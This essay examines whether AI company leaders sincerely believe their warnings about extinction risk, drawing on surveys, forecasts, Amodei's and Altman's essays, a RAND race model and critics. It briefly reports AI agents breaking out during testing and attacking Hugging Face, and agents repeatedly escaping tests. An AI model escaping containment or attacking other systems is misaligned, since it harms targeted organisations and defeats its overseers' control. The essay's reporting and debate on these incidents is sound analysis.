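Neither argument reaches a conclusion about what anyone believes. Inferring "the speaker doesn't mean it" from "this warning is profitable" requires the false assumption that people disbelieve whatever they profit from saying. Dentists make money from the belief that sugar rots teeth, and they hold it sincerely. A financial motive does make a statement weaker evidence of what the speaker believes, because a dentist who didn't believe that sugar rots teeth would still have a reason to say so.

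Whether danger sells is also less clear than Serazio suggests. He has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials encourage people to let AI organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or help with a eulogy. If fear of extinction sold products, one would expect some trace of it in the messages that companies spend the most money on.

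The commercials may be aimed at customers and the warnings at investors. That would rescue the argument, but it needs evidence about investors, and there is little. Jacobin notes that the warnings haven't hurt business, but business might have been better without them. The closest available comparison is with Meta and Mistral, which also need capital for AI, but Zuckerberg and Mensch play down the danger. If warning of extinction reliably raised money, it would be odd that neither has tried it. However, Mistral's models are less capable than its American competitors', so Mensch may gain more by belittling their claims than by repeating them.

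### Whether the leaders believe it

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks the evidence refutes the cynics outright. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) considers several motives people attribute to the companies: to hype their product, to distract the public from nearer harms, and, most popularly, to bring about rules that would shut out smaller competitors. He offers three arguments against all of them.

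Alexander begins with experts who have no AI company to promote. In a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences answered questions about risk. According to Alexander, most were academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also cites the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%, and Yoshua Bengio has warned of a "catastrophic impact". The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, though he is the one we would expect to give warnings if they were salesmanship.

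Alexander overstates Hinton's independence, since Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and left so that he could speak freely. The AI Now Institute cites a survey in which 76% of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That doesn't show that they dismiss the warnings, because a researcher can think that AGI needs a new idea and also that it might be a disaster when it comes.

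Executives may not share outsiders' worries, since a salesman can repeat a widely held opinion without believing it. Still, the heads of AI companies read the same research as everyone else and see new models first. If over half the researchers in the field give a 10% chance of catastrophe, it takes more than a financial motive to show that the executives who say the same are all faking.

Alexander also points to former employees of the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which could have cost him $2 million in equity. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. It's hard to see why someone who thought the danger was a marketing device would risk $2 million for the freedom to talk about it. He may have had other reasons to want that freedom, such as a grievance against OpenAI, but he then used it to start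 a non-profit that warns about AI.

Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity by leaving Anthropic. Tenbarge writes that he had reportedly worked there for about six weeks, or a few months at most. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says that people have lied about how long Coxon was at Anthropic, and that he spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, most of it at OpenAI. Employees usually earn their shares over several years. If Coxon left Anthropic within months, he mostly gave up shares he would have earned by staying. That is a real loss, but it depends on what he would otherwise have done.

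Coxon's account of his colleagues is better evidence than what he gave up. He was in a position to check whether they sincerely believe AI might kill everyone, and he said that they do as he was leaving, when he no longer needed to please them. Marcus accepts this account, although he gains nothing by conceding that insiders are afraid. He rejects the prediction itself and complains that a constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's actual harms worse.

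Kokotajlo and Coxon never ran an AI company, so their sincerity doesn't settle whether Altman or Amodei is sincere. Alexander's second argument is that the leaders themselves were giving these warnings before they had anything to sell. His best example is Amodei, who took part in a discussion about superintelligence with several others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the view that it could destroy humanity. The transcript is dated 27 October 2013 and runs to 62 pages. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist then, and Amodei wasn't working in technology.

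In a podcast interview in July 2017, Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, described his job as mainly safety. He had one colleague on the safety team, and a third person was about to join. He was already afraid that companies would race each other and let safety slide, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. According to a New Yorker account quoted by Alexander, Hedley presented OpenAI's executives with a plan to avoid a catastrophic arms race by forming a coalition of AI laboratories. As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

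This record is strong evidence in Amodei's case. Somebody who privately thought the danger was nonsense would have had almost no reason to spend pages discussing it in 2013, so the ratio introduced earlier is well above 1. Altman's case is weaker. He warned about superintelligence in 2015, only months before he co-founded OpenAI, and a determined cynic can treat the warning as groundwork for the company. The story about Brockman may even support the cynic, since Hedley remembers an executive focused on fundraising. If the story is accurate, it shows concern about a race in Amodei's part of the company and impatience with that concern among more senior people.

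Old warnings also can't show that a belief has lasted. Newport claimed in 2025 that OpenAI had changed its mind, which is consistent with everything in the 2013 transcript. People do sometimes talk themselves out of a fear once they stand to make a lot of money if it is unfounded. But Amodei's public warnings have grown longer and more specific as Anthropic has grown richer, which is not what we would usually expect if he were talking himself out of his fear.

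Finally, Alexander argues that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, makes the point with an imaginary salesman for the Cursed Microwave, which cooks perfectly but paralyses the whole family so that none of them can ever work again. The salesman suggests that they go on welfare, then brings up the radiation. An ordinary company with such a product would keep quiet about its dangers.

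Public opinion is some evidence against the theory that the warnings are a distraction. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that losing jobs to AI was the most common fear in every state, and that 64% of people held it. Amodei predicts such job losses, and an executive who wanted to distract people from the harms that worry them would hardly predict the one that worries them most. The theory could still hold in a narrower form, in which the warnings distract people from harms such as plagiarism and water use. These are Alexander's examples of neglected harms, and Amodei gives them much less attention in his warnings.

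But the argument from stupidity shows only that frightening the public is a risky way to sell AI, and companies sometimes adopt risky or foolish strategies. It also assumes a single audience. A warning that AI will replace jobs could repel voters but attract fund managers who expect to own part of the technology. The poor quality of the sales pitch therefore makes a deliberate plot less likely, but this is the weakest of the three arguments, and Amodei's statements in 2013 are stronger evidence.

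### What the staff expect, and how the forecasts turned out

Answers to an internal poll are less of a public performance than executives' speeches. In August 2026, Anthropic put similar questions to its staff and to the American public. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the staff who answered expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

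*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes how the two samples differed. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from every department and did not weight their answers. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. The public could answer "don't know", as 12% to 21% did depending on the question, and the analysis left those answers out. Employees could not, though they could skip a question. These differences could not plausibly explain a gap of 52 percentage points. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the public's figure rose from 39% to 44%.

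The researchers also used Anthropic's economic model to calculate the growth that each person's answers implied. According to Park, the median for 2030 was 5.4% among the public and 17.1% among the staff. The staff figure is within the 10–20% a year that Amodei has called possible. If he were exaggerating for investors' benefit, the people who build the models would probably expect less growth than he does, but they don't seem to.

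The survey of Anthropic's employees calls for caution because the company ran and published it while considering a sale of shares, and a finding that the staff expect an economic miracle is excellent publicity. Employees who own shares also have a motive to be hopeful, and people who doubted the technology were less likely to join. Both make the staff's expectations less reliable as forecasts but not less sincere, and the salesmanship view is a claim about sincerity.

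A bigger limitation is that the survey covered what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, and how it will affect employees' work, but not extinction. An employee could expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and look forward to it without fear. So the survey is good evidence that Anthropic's staff believe in the power of their product, but hardly any evidence that they fear it. Outsiders have to rely on what employees say for evidence of fear. In 2026, for example, several wrote online that AI could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport was appalled by those posts and thought they were entirely sincere.

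If the companies had exaggerated in order to sell, progress should have fallen well short of their forecasts by now. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, checked 18 months of predictions from several groups for *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and "only a little".

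Some forecasts were far too conservative. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, expected AI to score 32% on the very hard mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2024, half of whom saw a 10% chance of catastrophe, gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI had found to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted something of the kind in July 2025, and Marcus had called it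 "pure fantasy".

These results count against Newport's account of why OpenAI launched Sora. He thought OpenAI had discovered that its technology wasn't powerful enough to deliver what the company had promised, but within a year that technology was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. If OpenAI's leaders did lose faith in the technology in 2025, they soon had reason to regain it.

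Todd's "only a little" is generous. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18, so some predicted events took three times as long as forecast. That is a serious error for anyone who hired or fired people based on those forecasts. Todd also isn't a neutral judge, since critics had accused him of believing the companies' hype and his scoring vindicates him. But most of the scores rest on published figures that others can check.

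The scoring also leaves out the claims that matter most here. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on growth or employment so far, as most forecasters expected. Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs could come true as late as 2030, so it is too early to judge. No one could confirm a warning of extinction, because no one would survive it. The record does show that people who dismissed the companies' claims about capability as hype were mostly wrong, so they now need another reason to dismiss the claims about danger.

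### Sincere warnings and convenient timing

Someone who sincerely fears AI still decides when to say so, to whom, and how loudly. Altman's record shows how hard it is to tell whether conviction or commercial interest drives those decisions. He played down AGI around the time GPT-5 disappointed, and joined the calls to slow down a year later, with far stronger models and a possible stock-market launch ahead. A salesman would behave like this, promising less when the product disappoints and more when it impresses. An honest person who adjusts his beliefs to the evidence would too, so the pattern doesn't help us choose between the two explanations.

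Sincerity and salesmanship lead to different statements when the evidence about a model conflicts with the company's financial interests. If a company is raising funds on a weak model, a salesman has every reason to exaggerate what it can do, while an honest executive would admit that it had made him less worried. If the model is strong, the most informative warnings are those that could hurt the company, for example by leading a customer to delay a purchase. The calls for a slowdown may be such warnings, because investors who are paying for rapid growth don't want to hear that it should stop. But those investors would hardly mind if they expected nobody to act on the suggestion.

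Serazio begins his article with the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training more powerful models, and notes that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment have followed. The money makes recent warnings harder to interpret than old ones, even from the same person. When Amodei worried about superintelligence in 2013, he had no shares to sell. He may be just as sincere now, but his recent statements alone would give an outsider much less reason to think so.

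## The view that the companies mean it and are right to keep building

Amodei says he builds AI despite fearing it because he can make it safer that way than by staying out. He defended this position in two essays in the autumn of 2026. Altman defends OpenAI on somewhat different grounds. If either is right, a company can take the danger seriously while building a technology that might kill everyone, so critics would have to judge it by how it builds AI rather than by the fact that it does.

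### The argument from participation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's strategy as a middle way between the mistakes of building AI too fast, which is reckless, and staying out, which deprives people of its benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian governments. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers change the odds of disaster by how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

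His case, the argument from participation, comes to roughly this:

1. Many companies and governments can build powerful AI, and some of them will, whatever any one company does.
2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on who builds it and how.
3. A company at or near the frontier can change how the others build it, and a company far behind mostly can't.
4. Staying near the frontier takes competitive models, and enough revenue to train the next ones.
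5. So a company that takes the danger seriously can have good reason to build powerful AI and sell it.

The argument shows only that a serious company might build AI, not that any particular company is serious. It is also a better explanation of why companies build AI than of why they hurry.

OpenAI has long defended its own participation by arguing for gradual public release, which requires it to build models. Its reasoning is that if people get each model soon after it becomes possible, they find its faults while those faults are still minor, and governments and businesses can adapt before the next one arrives. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman added that commercial competition gives people choice and helps prevent power from concentrating. Amodei is warier of competition, which he thinks can start a "race to the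 bottom".

Gradual release works only if people have enough time to adapt between releases, and ChatGPT, its most famous example, set off a race that shortened that time. Altman now partly accepts this objection. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, he said in the summer of 2026 that developers may have to pace AI to give society time "to harden" against new capabilities. Gradual release also offers little protection against harm that happens before release, as in the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents broke out during testing.

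### Race to the top

Amodei hopes to influence other companies through what he calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. He stresses that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Anthropic tries to show that a responsible practice is possible, and market pressure then pushes its competitors to copy it. His best example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Competitors can also adopt any safety research that Anthropic publishes.

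In September 2026, Amodei's first essay committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman replied the same day that it was a great idea and that OpenAI would do it too (quoted in full in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). This was only a promise, which is easier to copy than a practice. Altman also wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, so he may have been moving that way already. Still, Amodei's theory predicts this kind of response, and we wouldn't expect it if competition always drove standards down.

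The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment story but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whichever practice they think it values, giving competitors a false idea of what attracts talent. His main objection is that Anthropic encourages two races at once: one to superintelligence, by building ever stronger models, and one to the "top", by behaving better than its competitors. Whether the second race makes up for the first depends on how good Anthropic's standards are, and Mowshowitz thinks they are still "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, even companies that copied those standards perfectly would be unable to control superintelligence, and the first race would bring it sooner.

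Amodei concedes much of this. He admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, and that one that is behind can still influence others for the better, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues that if second place gives a company most of that influence, the case for leading depends on the remaining influence outweighing the extra speed. Amodei doesn't estimate either, but says Anthropic's record validates the strategy because it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz considers the record mixed, because Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

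### Why companies race when they would rather slow down

By September 2026 Amodei had decided that careful building was no longer enough and that companies also had to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been helping to build its own successors since roughly that summer, and progress had become drastically faster. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

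People who believe this may keep racing because competition is too intense for any company to slow down alone, rather than because they are hypocrites. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies gave this explanation in a petition that summer, according to Axios. Amodei had made the same point in 2024, when he compared his decision to hold back Claude to a prisoner's dilemma. According to *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), he wanted to change the incentives so that the dilemma disappeared.

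*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the think tank RAND, works out when such a race is a prisoner's dilemma. Its players are countries, but the model applies equally well to companies. Being first to build AGI is worth A, and being second is worth B. Two companies that go at the same speed have an even chance of coming first. If only one races, by neglecting safety, the other still comes first with probability x. If either races, both lose c, which represents the added danger of catastrophe.

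If, for illustration, A is 10, B is 2, x is ¼ and c is 1, a company that slows down alone has an expected payoff of ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 2 − 1 = 3. In each pair in the table, Company 1's expected payoff comes first.

| | Company 2 slows down | Company 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 slows down** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Company 1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Company 2 slows down, Company 1 gets 7 by racing and 6 by slowing down. If Company 2 races, Company 1 gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing down. Company 1 therefore does better by racing whatever Company 2 does, and the same is true of Company 2. They both race and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both slowed down. This result doesn't require greed, because a founder who wanted to come first only to make AI safe, and who valued that at 10, would face the same payoffs.

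Now suppose that both companies come to think the danger is greater, so that c is 3.

| | Company 2 slows down | Company 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 slows down** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Company 1 races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Neither company would now want to break a joint slowdown, because racing against a competitor that has slowed down yields 5, while slowing down too yields 6. But if the competitor races, racing is still the better reply. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and its outcome depends on whether the companies trust each other. The dilemma becomes a coordination game when c exceeds (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which is 2 with these numbers.

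With c at 3, a company should slow down if it is more than two-thirds confident that its competitor will. With c at 20, it should slow down if it is more than 10% confident, because the chance of avoiding so large a loss is worth the risk of falling behind. On this model, the more a company fears catastrophe, the less assurance it should demand before slowing down. This is a problem for an executive who talks about extinction but insists on waiting for everyone else. The executive's best reply is that there are more than two companies. If five competitors each have a 50% chance of slowing down, and decide independently, the chance that all of them will is only about 3%.

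Governments or the companies could also change the game. A fine of 3 for racing would make slowing down the better choice in the first table, whatever the competitor did. An agreement to share profits that made coming second worth 8 would turn that table into a coordination game. Verification can work without changing any payoff. If each company could see the other start to race and match it at once, neither could race alone, so they would be choosing between 6 each and 5 each.

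By this standard, OpenAI's latest proposal is incomplete. Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to prove that safeguards are in place before passing each one. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. As it stands, a company that expects others to cheat gets no new reason to slow down from the proposal. Amodei's evaluators are meant to do the checking.

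Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because the returns along the way then matter more than the final prize. If so, the companies have started discussing a joint slowdown at an unpromising time. Amodei would answer that an earlier slowdown would have been of little use.

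### Whether someone else would have built it

The tables assume that one racing company creates all of the shared danger and a second adds none. This assumption favours the companies, and without it the best choice can change. Suppose each company's payoff falls by 3 if one company races and by 6 if both do. A company whose competitor is racing then gets 0 by racing and 1 by slowing down, so it should slow down even though it will probably lose. Abraham and colleagues list the possibility that a second racer adds danger among the limits of their model. Whether it does is the central question for the argument from participation, which fails if each careful newcomer makes the race more dangerous.

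The history of the industry is not reassuring, because people worried about AI have repeatedly added new competitors. Altman was already warning about superintelligence when he co-founded OpenAI. People uneasy about OpenAI's approach to safety left and founded Anthropic. Musk called for a moratorium on training more powerful models and launched Grok within months. According to The Economist's *Artificially incautious*, which describes the industry in mid-2025, they all reason that others would press on if they stopped, so they might as well press on too. Each of them may be right about the others, but the race they treat as a fact of life exists partly because companies reason this way.

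Even if someone was always going to build powerful AI, a new company can affect when it gets built. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If competition from Anthropic has brought that point forward by a year, the world has lost about as much time as he now hopes to gain.

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, early haste brought useful research subjects sooner without shortening the time available to study them. That is a good answer for technical research, but Amodei also wants more time for public debate, and legislators could have used an extra year in 2023 as well as in 2026. The answer also doesn't help if the additional competitors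 are still speeding up development now.

Amodei says that Anthropic can reduce the overall risk compared with a world in which it didn't exist. Neither he nor his critics can check this, because nobody knows what would have happened without the company. Without a competitor known for safety, OpenAI might have been more careless, or it might have felt less need to hurry. Amodei and his critics can answer smaller questions, such as whether competitors adopt a practice after Anthropic does, and how quickly competitors release a new model after Anthropic launches one.

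### Whether it matters who builds it

Amodei's strongest argument that it matters who builds AI concerns China. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if those projects avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. American companies can therefore slow down only by as much as they lead. If Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company could catch up in around six months, that lead would allow a much shorter delay than the year or two Amodei wants, and the rest would depend on an agreement with Beijing.

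Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated", since a better model doesn't by itself give a country the factories, minerals and engineers it needs to build a drone fleet. He also says Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control and then assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. This is unfair, because Amodei presents loss of control and military domination as alternatives. Amodei's phrase "carefully preventing" is harder to defend, because the same essay describes the Hugging Face attack by an American company's agents and says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

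Every developer can believe that it should be the one to win the race. Anthropic's view that careful companies should lead would slow the race only if the less careful companies recognised that they were not careful enough to lead.

### Whether the argument excuses too much

A company needs revenue to buy chips, and it needs chips to stay at the frontier. It could use that reasoning to justify advertising, a military contract or any launch rushed through safety review. If the reasoning justified all of these, a company's commercial conduct would not be evidence for or against its seriousness, and neither its defenders nor its critics could cite it. Defenders who want to credit Anthropic for its commercial conduct therefore have to say which actions the need to compete would not justify.

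Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Altman and Brockman write that they would give up on superintelligence rather than let it take control of the future away from people. These are large promises, but none of the three says what discovery would lead him to stop or give up.

The companies also judge their own case. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar David Karpf (2026) believes Amodei means what he says, though Karpf won't say the same of Altman or Musk. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, that it is boasting of a $30 trillion market as it prepares to sell shares, and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise any that get in its way.

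The share sale is weaker evidence than Karpf thinks. On Amodei's theory, a company has to stay at the frontier to influence it, and that takes capital, so a sincere company might well sell shares too. Karpf also overstates things when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei's first essay calls for governments to make other companies accept evaluators. Karpf's point about who decides in the meantime is stronger. Until such a law exists, Anthropic's leaders judge whether their lead does more good than harm, and they stand to make a great deal of money if they decide that it does. They may still be right, but outsiders should want that judgement from someone who doesn't own shares in the company. Mowshowitz, who supports several of Amodei's policies, thinks the two races together are a poor deal.

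### What would count against this view

If the view is right, companies should respond when a competitor shows restraint. OpenAI gave them a chance to do so in August 2026, when it announced that it was pausing some model work over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its safeguards were solid enough for it not to slow down. Within four weeks Amodei was calling for everyone to slow down, and in November he announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run. This partly supports the view, but he attributed his change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face attack, not to OpenAI's pause. If a company repeatedly used its competitors' pauses to pull ahead, it would be hard to believe that it had been racing only because they were.

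The argument also requires that companies influence each other mainly towards safer practices. If competitors copied Anthropic's products but ignored its safety practices, or if Anthropic kept loosening its own rules to match theirs, the race to the top would fail as a justification, however sincerely Amodei believed in it.

The most revealing test of whether the companies mean it would be to offer them a joint slowdown. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma will slow down less on their own than they would if their rivals had to slow down too. Anthropic's new waiting period fits this pattern. Landymore reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei had called for 60. Suppose a government now offered to impose 60 days on every leading developer, with inspectors and penalties. A company that wanted to slow down but feared falling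 behind should accept, even if it lost a lead by doing so. If it lobbied for an exemption instead, it could no longer cite the dilemma as its reason for moving fast.

Amodei could make his promise to stop testable as well by naming in advance which experimental results would convince him that Anthropic can't build AI safely.

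## The view that they mean it but do not act in proportion

Many critics accept that the people running AI companies are afraid of what they are building, but argue that frightened people ought to behave quite differently. One such critic is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He vouched for his colleagues' sincerity, but Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that he also warned that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence.

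Some of these critics share the fear and think the companies are doing far too little about it. Others think the fear is exaggerated but see no reason to let the people who hold it regulate themselves.

### Critics who share the fear

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed, which called reducing the risk "a global priority". In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) now argues that this should come before other priorities, because every other effort at resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. A company can treat reducing the risk as a priority and still put a product launch first, which an overriding priority would rule out.

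In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, Krueger called the theory that the warnings are salesmanship "demonstrably false", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca, though he allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. He thinks they are scared of what they are a few years from building, want something to defuse the race, and mostly don't believe that anything can.

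In July 2026 Krueger and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, were among the experts who rated companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Krueger called the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". He welcomed chief executives' gestures towards a joint slowdown, but said they still weren't telling people how urgent the risk was or how unprepared they were. Russell said that companies had backed away from promises to release systems only with adequate safeguards, and were now planning to release them even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

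Parts of both comments are now out of date. In September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to release models whatever the tests show. The same month, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted being unprepared about as plainly as Krueger could ask, in comments on the state of alignment research. Neither event counts against Russell's charge that the promises themselves have become weaker.

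Zvi Mowshowitz made the same complaint about Amodei's January essay in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He liked much of the essay and thought slightly better of Anthropic for it, but he took its central message to be that AI might kill everyone and that one should be careful not to call for anything too burdensome. Amodei described five grave dangers, yet called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" and saw a path only to "a slight moderation". Amodei didn't discuss building the capacity to slow down later if the evidence required it.

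Mowshowitz quotes another critic, Harlan Stewart, who noticed that the burden of proof had moved. In 2023 Anthropic's stated policy was to assume that making AI safe might be extremely hard until there was sufficient evidence that it wasn't. In 2026 Amodei wanted "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" before taking much more significant action.

Eight months later Amodei was calling for a slowdown himself. In his defence, he had said he would wait for concrete evidence, and he changed his mind when it arrived. But that evidence was AI agents attacking another company. Waiting for concrete evidence is reasonable only if people can recover from the first serious accident, and in the worst cases Amodei describes, they could not.

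### Critics who doubt the danger

David Karpf replied to Coxon two days after the resignation, in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026). He accepts that insiders believe their warnings but denies that this gives anyone else a reason to believe them. He thinks the insiders have persuaded one another. Most people who work on AI safety, he says, belong to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to improving its members' reasoning, which he regards as close to a cult. He says its members think they are more gifted than everyone else, so they trust themselves to manage the danger and distrust governments. In his view, each chief executive has convinced himself that the fate of humanity depends on his company developing the technology first. Karpf concludes that they will abandon any promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

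The diagnosis of a cult might explain the views of some of Anthropic's staff, but hardly those of Hinton and Bengio, or of the hundreds of conference researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Karpf's argument doesn't depend on it, though. If people with unusual confidence in their own judgement are in a race that each thinks he must win, outsiders have reason to want someone else in charge, and more reason if the danger is real. Karpf himself expects a less dramatic harm, in which companies make everything worse as they rush towards an imaginary future.

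A week later Karpf applied this distrust to Amodei's plan for outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose enormous fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects evaluators who earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn to end up applying for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that approved Enron's books. This is a prediction from incentives, and some people do turn down higher pay to stay independent, but Amodei's plan would be more convincing if it could work without relying on evaluators to do so.

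On the same day as Karpf's first post, the journalist Alex Shultz published *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down* (2026), which set the industry's warnings beside its other news that week. Heavily redacted Pentagon contracts suggested that AI companies were more deeply involved in military development than people had known. AI agents kept escaping from tests, and companies admitted this late, "with a shoulder shrug". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

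Shrugging off an escaped agent is better evidence for Shultz's thesis than the Pentagon contracts are. A company might work for the Pentagon because it sincerely fears China. But anyone who agrees with Hubinger should treat an escaped agent as an emergency, and reporting one promptly gives competitors no advantage. Shultz wrote a few days before Amodei, Altman and Musk called for pacing, so his title may have been more accurate then than it is now.

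### The argument from proportion

The reasoning that these critics share, or at least apply to the companies, runs roughly as follows:

1. Some people who lead AI companies put the chance of catastrophe at 10–25%.
2. Anyone who believes that their own work carries such a risk should accept very large costs to reduce it, and should stop if they can't.
3. The companies accept modest costs and carry on.
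4. So their conduct is out of proportion to their beliefs.

The first premise is true of fewer people than critics tend to suggest. Amodei has given figures in that range. So have some researchers, including Hubinger and Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda, but they don't run the companies. Nanda thinks the chance of extinction is at least 10% and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Zuckerberg hasn't offered a number, and Mensch thinks the extreme risks are science fiction. Anyone using the argument against either of them has to supply and defend the probability themselves.

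The second premise needs more work, because what a company should do about a risk depends on how much its actions would change the risk, not on the risk's size. Suppose, for illustration, that giving up $10 billion in revenue would lower the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. American regulators commonly treat preventing one death as worth more than $10 million. So a company with very little influence over the outcome could still have to make large sacrifices. But even a 25% chance of catastrophe is no reason to make a sacrifice that would change nothing.

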